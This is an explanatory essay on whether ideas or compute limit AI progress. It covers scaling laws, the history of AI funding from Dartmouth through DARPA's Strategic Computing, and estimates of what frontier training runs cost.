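# How rising compute costs changed who can fund frontier AI

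## What it means for AI progress to be limited by ideas or by compute

For decades, artificial intelligence (AI) research was cheap compared with big science. Researchers needed salaries and computer time, and public agencies, above all the American military's research offices, paid for much of the work. Since about 2012, progress at the frontier (the most capable general models of a given date) has come to depend on very large amounts of computing, which now costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. On one account, this change moved leadership in AI toward states, cloud companies and defence budgets. Testing that account requires first establishing whether a shortage of good ideas or a shortage of computing power limited AI before, and which limits it now.

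### Training, compute and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that developers adjust step by step during training. In the first stage, pretraining, computers run the model over a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness what pretraining has already produced.

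Compute is the computing work that goes into building or running a model and, by extension, the chips that do it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb gives the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to multiply by the parameter and add the result, and about four to work out how to adjust it. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 46 years for that, and a thousand such chips would need 17 days. Developers also use compute for experiments and trial runs (research compute) and for answering users' requests (inference), which this figure doesn't include.

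### Scaling laws and why funders liked them

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the size of a training run to the error of the resulting model. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

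L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the error added by the finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text, and the formula gives the combination with the lowest loss.

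In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated the best split in three ways, and each time found that model size and text should grow at roughly the same rate, or a little over threefold each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times the text. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

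The same work let a developer read off roughly what a model of a given size ought to cost in compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 1/46 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 |
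| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters takes about a hundred times the compute, and the returns diminish. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses exponents α and β of about 0.35. At those values, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the avoidable error (the error above the irreducible level, E), and halving it takes roughly fifty times the compute. A developer who wants steady improvement from scale alone therefore has to keep multiplying the budget.

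Later work has qualified the details of the Chinchilla rule. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other teams have confirmed that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, though one team found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later developers have gone far above Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. The original study also had limits: Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare, and they saw signs that the curve bends at high budgets.

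For a funder, having a scaling law at all matters more than its exact constants. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once. A law fitted on small, cheap runs lets them estimate the result of the expensive run before paying for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained the appeal to Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said companies loved pretraining because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas paying for research means telling researchers to go and come up with something.

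The forecast covers only loss and does not directly predict revenue or usefulness. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no equally clean law for reinforcement learning.

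### The marginal dollar

AI progress is best described as limited by compute when an extra dollar spent on compute would speed it up more than an extra dollar spent on researchers or new methods, and as limited by ideas when the reverse is true.

AI progress can be limited by ideas and compute at the same time. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if a laboratory with $10 million a year spends $2 million on researchers and $8 million on chips, an extra dollar for researchers adds about five times as much as an extra dollar for chips, so the laboratory is limited by ideas. If it swaps the two amounts, an extra dollar for chips adds over three times as much as one for researchers, so it is limited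 by compute. At $5.5 million for researchers and $4.5 million for chips, an extra dollar adds the same amount either way. Doubling only the chips then speeds progress by 37%, doubling only the researchers speeds it by 46%, and doubling both doubles the pace. These results depend on the assumed exponents and on how easily chips are assumed to substitute for researchers (the elasticity of substitution).

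Funders can't buy ideas as predictably as they can buy chips. They can pay researchers, but the research may not produce useful ideas, so a cautious funder may prefer chips even where research has the higher expected return. Heavy spending on compute is therefore weak evidence that compute was the scarce input.

The value of an idea can also depend on how much compute a laboratory has. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token, saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such an idea is worth far more to a laboratory that can afford large training runs. Small laboratories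 might therefore still be unable to compete even if ideas were scarcer than compute.

Finding a good idea can take much less computing power than convincing everyone else of it. In Sutskever's account of the field, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present era in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He doubts that proving a new idea takes the largest computers. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

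Sutskever said in 2025 that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that research was becoming the limit on progress again, "just with big computers". Newer data from OpenAI, which has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, complicates this view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that, as his title puts it, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Pretraining is clearly still improving, but more compute and better methods both lower the loss, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

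Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, which get better results from the same compute or less. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported his statement in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Yet Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Both can be true if much of the money went to experiments and to serving customers, and less to any single training run.

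The closest outside look comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance for researchers. However, estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli disputes the 80%, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute, and that counting this extra compute brings the share of AI assistance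 below half. AI assistance also runs on chips, so some of what the formula counts as labour is now a compute cost.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument for the importance of compute predates all of these figures. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have eventually won by a large margin. Researchers, he says, repeatedly work as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first and then stalls, while computation becomes far cheaper and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes them.

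Chess is Sutton's clearest example. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, starting with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

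The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had designed them to allow for an object appearing anywhere in a picture, and people still had to choose each network's structure and assemble its training data. Sutton grants part of this in his essay, where he lists that design among the few things modern vision systems keep. Brooks proposed counting everything a solution requires, including human effort and electricity. Chinchilla is a fair illustration of the point, because DeepMind got a much better model from the same compute budget after researchers worked out how to divide it.

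The two essays differ more over money than over method. Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, which would let a university with a flat budget buy more compute every year. But when the leading developers increase their compute faster than the price falls, the university has to spend more to keep up. Brooks anticipated this problem in 2019, noting that chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could supply the computation for many networks at the time, which put the work beyond individuals and even large university departments. He concluded that this was not a sustainable way to make progress. That prediction has held up poorly so far, because the large companies have kept paying and their models have kept improving.

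### Four claims

The view that rising compute costs handed AI to states, cloud companies and defence budgets combines four claims:

1. The binding constraint on frontier AI, the input whose shortage slows progress most, shifted from ideas toward compute.
2. That shift changed who can pay for frontier work.
3. The new payers are states, defence ministries and hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that build and rent out data centres on the largest scale.
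4. Governments' leverage over AI, their practical ability to change what developers do, changed as a result.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. Compute could be the scarce input and still get cheap fast enough for the old funders to keep up. The old funders could have dropped out and been replaced mainly by private investors and paying customers, with states in a minor role. And a government might gain power over developers through laws or export controls that depend little on who pays for the chips.

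AI may have been short of compute all along. Sutskever recalls that researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to produce convincing results, and Sutton gives even earlier examples. What changed around 2020 was that scaling laws gave funders a reason to believe that a very large purchase of compute would pay off.

The four claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Nobody can spend the same extra dollar on both compute and ideas to see which helps more, so testing whether compute is the binding constraint requires economic models, whose results depend on their assumptions. Laboratories that came near the frontier on small budgets are a more direct test of whether large outlays are necessary, provided they did not rely on a richer laboratory's models. Historical funding records show who used to pay, and cost estimates show who could afford to pay now.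 Counts of models and machines show who trains the models and who owns the machines, but sometimes another party pays, so company accounts and public budgets are needed to trace the money to customers, investors or the state. Public budgets need careful reading because the sums an agency requests, a legislature grants and the agency finally commits by contract can all differ. Accounts show little about leverage, so the evidence for it comes from cases in which a government tried to change a developer's conduct and from how the developer responded.

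## Funding records from 1956 to 2014

Private money launched AI as a field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence", their name for the subject. The foundation granted $7,500, or about $90,000 today, mainly for the academics' summer salaries, and companies paid for their own staff. (Conversions to today's dollars are approximate and use the US consumer price index.) Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM gave the young academics credibility they might otherwise have lacked, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an official history of public support for American computing. IBM then became less interested, and an internal report from about 1960 opposed broad support for AI.

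The armed forces were already paying for related work. The Air Force paid for almost all of Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, and for the computer that ran it. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" from a military-funded electronics laboratory. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students.

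### ARPA's grants

Funding grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computing research. From 1963, ARPA concentrated its AI money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, had $2.3 million a year, about $25 million in today's money. It spent roughly a third of that on AI, with few specific objectives.

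In *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's later AI programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon on how little ARPA asked in return: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". As drawbacks, they note that a few universities took most of the money, and that the office's directors often came from the laboratories they funded and later returned to them. Funding was concentrated partly because large computers were too expensive for the office to equip every university.

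### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1969, amid opposition to the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to a defence bill limited the Pentagon to funding research of direct use to a specific military function. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon had already changed its own policies and kept the changes. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, tightened funding terms further by asking of every proposal what was new and how anyone would measure its success. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

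Heilmeier also cut speech research. In 1971, DARPA had committed $3 million a year for five years (about $100 million in total in today's money) to programs that could understand 1,000 spoken words. One Carnegie Mellon program came close to the goal or passed it, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. DARPA ended the work without the planned second stage.

People usually call such slumps in AI funding and interest "AI winters". In the United States, the first AI winter mainly changed what the money was spent on. DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research in the early 1970s, and its 1980 budget set aside 42%. DARPA's total funding fell in real terms between 1970 and 1976, but the National Research Council found that AI funding for the three main universities did not fall much.

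Britain cut its funding more deeply. In 1971 the head of the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill had no background in AI, spent 39 days on the work and charged £491.40. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses archives to show that the council steered this apparently independent report from the beginning, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have worried about costs. In the report, published in 1973, Lighthill approved of AI as a tool for automating factories and for studying the brain, but dismissed the attempt to build general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two.

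One of Lighthill's objections was that more computer power would not help much, because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying sequences of steps and has ten options at each step. There are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, so a computer a million times as fast gets only six steps further. If Lighthill was right, the field needed ideas for how to ignore most of the options more than it needed faster computers.

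Historians have long blamed the Lighthill report for a dramatic slowdown in British AI. Lighthill rejected this in 1982, writing that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI research flourish at Edinburgh, the main British centre. The report's effect in America is also disputed. The National Research Council links it to a Pentagon review, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics, but Saul Amarel, a later head of DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

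### Moravec, McCarthy and slow computers

Researchers at the time disagreed about whether a lack of good ideas was holding AI back. Hans Moravec, a Stanford student working on computer vision, blamed the computers in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered that figure to 100,000 because a clever program would not need to apply every operation to every part of an image. He also wrote that AI researchers had stopped mentioning the problem, partly because they feared funders would conclude the field was impractical.

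Money could have closed some of the gap. A PDP-10 cost about half a million dollars when new. The largest scientific computers, which physicists and chemists used heavily, were about 100 times as fast and sold for around $10 million. An AI laboratory that bought one would still have had at most a thousandth of the computing power it needed.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that an Apollo-scale programme could connect a million of the new single-chip processors within ten years for a few billion dollars. No government tried it, and AI laboratories kept using computers that ran about a million instructions per second until around 1990. The laboratories paid less for that speed as chips improved, and by the mid-1980s a workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars could match a million-dollar computer from the 1970s.

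McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. He also argued that if speed were the only thing missing, Moravec could demonstrate the solution on a single picture, which by Moravec's figures a PDP-10 could fully process in 160,000 seconds, or about two days.

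That test works for a finished method, but researchers usually find a method by trying many that fail, and they can't try many when each picture takes two days. Moravec had argued that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

Speech recognition, one of Sutton's examples of statistics beating hand-written knowledge, offers some evidence on who was right. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built a program based on statistics about which sounds and words follow one another. Later, at IBM, they had a program that recognised 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. Their company, Dragon Systems, survived partly on government contracts and in 1997 sold a program for ordinary personal computers with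 a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Methods also improved over those two decades, but the central idea dated from about 1975 and became practical only with faster machines.

Before 2012, funders paid mostly for researchers and modest computers, partly because nobody sold the amount of computing that would have made the difference. "Idea-driven" is a fair description of what they funded, but it is doubtful that a lack of ideas held the field back.

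### The programmes of the 1980s

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan for "Fifth Generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason by formal logic. The government spent about ¥54 billion on it, a little over $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which cost £350 million over five years. The British government paid £200 million and companies paid the rest. The programme covered chips, software engineering and human–computer interfaces as well as AI.

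The American response was the largest. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology", and the agency committed to three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. By Roland and Shiman's count, DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the program from 1983 to 1993. That is about $2.8 billion in today's money, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

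Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The Strategic Computing programme supplied $49 million of the first figure and $115 million of the second, so most of the increase came from other federal programmes. The National Research Council's tables imply that the Pentagon paid about 84% of the total in both years. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Defence therefore dominated public spending on AI when AI was cheap, decades before the much larger defence requests of the 2020s.

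### Why the money bought no lasting lead

The programme did not produce machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman blame a failure to connect its parts. Faster chips were meant to go into new computers, which would run better AI software for the military demonstrations. DARPA went through at least eight management schemes in ten years, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 interrupted the work. These explanations are plausible, but the programme also had three deeper problems that better management would not have removed.

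Software was one reason the DARPA programme's gains in computing speed did little for its AI. DARPA had invested heavily in expert systems, which apply if-then rules that engineers write down after interviewing specialists. These systems worked in narrow areas and failed outside them. Faster computers applied the rules sooner but did not supply new ones. Robot vision also stalled, because nobody found a reliable way to turn millions of data points into an understanding of a scene.

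Commercial competition was also hard to beat. New companies sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language, until Sun Microsystems and others undercut them with general-purpose workstations and the market for LISP machines collapsed. DARPA's planners had largely overlooked the personal computer, whose makers eventually spent far more on research than the agency's billion dollars. Carnegie Mellon's third self-driving vehicle used a laptop developed independently of Strategic Computing. Thinking Machines, whose computers with thousands of processors were the programme's best-known product, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

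Successful research spread through DARPA's annual speech-recognition tests, which drew groups from Cambridge and France as well as American contractors. Every participant quickly adopted whatever worked best, which helped the field but gave no country or company a lasting advantage.

The plan called for computers that would run ten billion instructions a second, a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain at the time, so its mixed results don't show that compute was useless in the 1980s. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly attributes those results to bottlenecks that DARPA perhaps could not have overcome, because it was too early for many of its goals.

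The programme also had successes. Its speech and language projects met or exceeded their targets. By some accounts, a logistics planner that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War may have repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman judge that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though they also credit many other programmes and companies. Japan's project produced working parallel computers, but few people outside the project used them.

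A second AI winter followed. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, or from about $85 million to $46 million in today's money.

### Neural networks and two graphics cards

Training neural networks on examples, the method that revived the field, had been marginal in these programmes, and through the 1990s most AI researchers thought it unpromising. CIFAR, a Canadian charity that runs long-term research programmes with money from governments and private donors, was one of the places that kept supporting it. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, its first programme, in 1983, was on AI and robotics, and Geoffrey Hinton was in the first cohort. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because of its fellowship, and he has said elsewhere that he did not want to rely on American military money.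 In 2004 he and others, including Yoshua Bengio, persuaded the charity to start a programme on neural computation (CIFAR, 2024).

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters that learned to label photographs from 1.2 million examples. In that year's ImageNet competition the correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Nvidia had developed the cards for video games, so sales to players had in effect already funded the research behind them.

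The cards were cheap, but that much computing had only recently become affordable. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The kind of computer AI laboratories used until about 1990, which ran a million operations a second, would have needed some 15,000 years. The Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer with a peak speed of 160 million operations a second, would have needed over 90. About a hundred Cray-1s could in principle have done it in a year, if anyone had found a way to link them. They would have cost around $1 billion then, or more than $5 billion today. Only a state could have considered spending that much, and none had any reason to believe it would work.

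AlexNet's basic design dates from the 1980s, but its success also depended on newer techniques that made large networks easier to train, and on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs that academics had paid online workers to label. Still, the old design needed far more computing power than its inventors had, which fits Moravec's diagnosis better than McCarthy's.

Private companies were buying up the leading researchers before demand for compute took off and training runs became expensive. In 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million at auction for DNNresearch, a company with no products and no staff besides its founders, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that private investors had backed since 2010. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to about $650 million. Google already had plenty of computers and was paying for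 people who knew how to use them. By the definition in the previous section, this suggests that Google was still short of ideas, or at least of the few people who had them.

### How AI differed from big science

Several sciences became too expensive for universities and passed into the hands of states. Compared with them, AI before 2015 was tiny.

| Project | Years | Main payer | Cost at the time | In today's dollars |
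|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (first atomic bombs) | 1942–46 | US government | about $2 billion | about $37 billion |
| Apollo (Moon landings) | 1960–73 | US government | about $25 billion | about $250 billion |
| Project MAC, AI share | 1960s | ARPA | about $0.8 million a year | about $8 million a year |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | Japanese government | about ¥54 billion | about $1 billion |
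| Alvey Programme | 1983–88 | British government and industry | £350 million | about $1.5 billion |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | DARPA | $1 billion | about $2.8 billion |
| Purchase of DeepMind | 2014 | Google | $400–650 million | $550–900 million |

Member states have shared the costs of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, since 1954. The laboratory now spends over a billion Swiss francs a year.

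Cost was only one reason states paid for these projects. The atomic bomb had no lawful private buyer, and nobody could sell a Moon landing or the discovery of a particle for anything near its cost. The scientific basis was also fairly firm. The National Research Council contrasts Apollo, which was mainly engineering on an established scientific base, with DARPA's Strategic Computing program, whose goals required fundamental advances. States also had a rival to beat in building the bomb and landing on the Moon.

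In the 1980s, Japan was a rival in AI, but the field's scientific basis was weak and its costs were modest. Since 2020, scaling laws have made the results of larger training runs more predictable, and costs have risen to the level of big science projects. But unlike the atomic bomb, Apollo and CERN, AI has many paying customers. Google could use better speech and image recognition in its products as soon as it had them. If governments funded the earlier projects because there was no private buyer, high costs alone should not lead them to fund AI.

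These three cases cannot establish a general rule, because they are famous as examples of state funding. A fairer sample would include chip factories, which companies mostly pay for, often with subsidies, even though each costs many billions of dollars. This refutes the claim that very expensive technology always ends up with the state, but it doesn't show whether AI had to end up with companies or the state. We also can't compare what happened with a history in which AI stayed cheap.

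The funding records also have weaknesses. Much AI funding was part of larger computing programmes, so totals depend on what people counted as AI. The National Research Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews. It concluded that the returns on public investment were "clearly enormous" but admitted that they are hard to measure. Roland and Shiman began their book under a DARPA contract, lost the funding before they finished, and never got full access to the agency's files.

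Computing itself may be the closest precedent. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of giant computers that tracked Soviet bombers. The journalist Robert Buderi, quoted by Roland and Shiman, calls it the largest military research outlay since the Manhattan Project. IBM built the machines, used what it had learned in its own products and went on to dominate the commercial market. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, half by 1965 and 15% by 1979. Its share fell partly because a growing industry could pay for research out of its sales. The government kept funding basic work that companies neglected, including most computing research in universities.

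## Estimates of what a frontier model costs

The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet cost about $1,000 together, and anyone could look up the price. Most developers of frontier models now keep the size and cost of their training runs secret, so outsiders estimate how much computing a run took and then what that computing would have cost.

The early studies measured only compute. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth across 123 models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010, and about every ten months among the largest models since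 late 2015. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by more than 11 in a year, while doubling every ten months multiplies it by 2.3.

Even at the slower pace, training compute grew faster than chip prices fell. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 38% more computing each year, so a flat budget takes about seven years to reach ten times the compute. On Sevilla's figures, the compute used to train the largest models grew tenfold in under three years.

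### Putting a price on a training run

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to convert compute into dollar costs. They started with 796 notable models in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. From those released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, they selected the 41 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

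Their preferred measure is the amortised cost, which counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run:

amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours × 0.32 / 8,760

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. The factor 0.32 is roughly the fraction of value a chip loses in a year as better ones appear. That value includes the chip's share of the server and the network. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020, but cost about $25,000 with the rest of the server included and about $31,000 with the network as well. Electricity is an additional cost. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the total, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

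A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. The resulting estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because many developers own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company.

Neither figure includes salaries or experiments. Cottier and colleagues therefore estimated the full development cost of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's imitation of GPT-3. They counted the contributors listed for each model, estimated how much of their time each had spent on it, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total, research staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. With equity excluded, research staff accounted for between a fifth and a third.

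The share of development cost going to staff barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although rising compute costs might be expected to move a larger share of spending to hardware. The hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the number of listed contributors also rose, from 25 to 284.

Company figures for 2025 suggest that the staff share may have fallen since then. Epoch AI compiled the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents they published before listing on the stock market. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development (R&D) and $48 million on staff. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff. Staff thus took about a quarter of each company's combined spending on the two, slightly below the range for the four earlier models,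 even though the staff figures include employees outside research. Press reports on Anthropic give $4.1 billion for R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except serving customers, so its staff share could be anything up to about 40%.

### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. They estimated growth of 2.5 times a year when they used rental prices instead. The most expensive run they could price was GPT-4's, at $40 million, followed by Gemini Ultra's at $30 million. They extended the trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

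At the low end of the interval, growth of 2.0 times a year, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $560 million by the start of 2027, almost four years later. At the high end, 2.9 times a year, it would reach $2.3 billion.

That date is now weeks away, and the public estimates are nearer the low end. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and other evidence that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimated that training took 90 to 165 days and that renting each chip cost $1.50 to $3 per hour. The middle values of these ranges imply a total cost of roughly $400–500 million. The lowest values imply $130 million, and the highest $1.2 billion.

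Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It reached that figure both from rental prices and from the chips' loss in value plus electricity. Both calculations assume 246 million chip-hours, a number based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number.

Grok 4 cost more than the trend of 2.4-times annual growth implied, which was about $310 million for the costliest run of mid-2025. A year later, the costliest known run was below the trend. Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows that it cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, compared with about 18 times on the trend. These figures suggest that the highest known cost hardly rose after Grok 4.

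Insiders had expected training costs to grow faster. In April 2024 Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. The estimated cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, is about half that.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as large as Chinchilla's, would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. About 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days.

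The amortised method gives a similar answer. If each chip and its share of the server and network cost $40,000 (an assumed round number), and training starts as soon as the chip arrives, each chip loses about $1.47 of value per hour. Across all the chips, that comes to $102 million over the run. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.3 kilowatts on average, so electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds $9 million.

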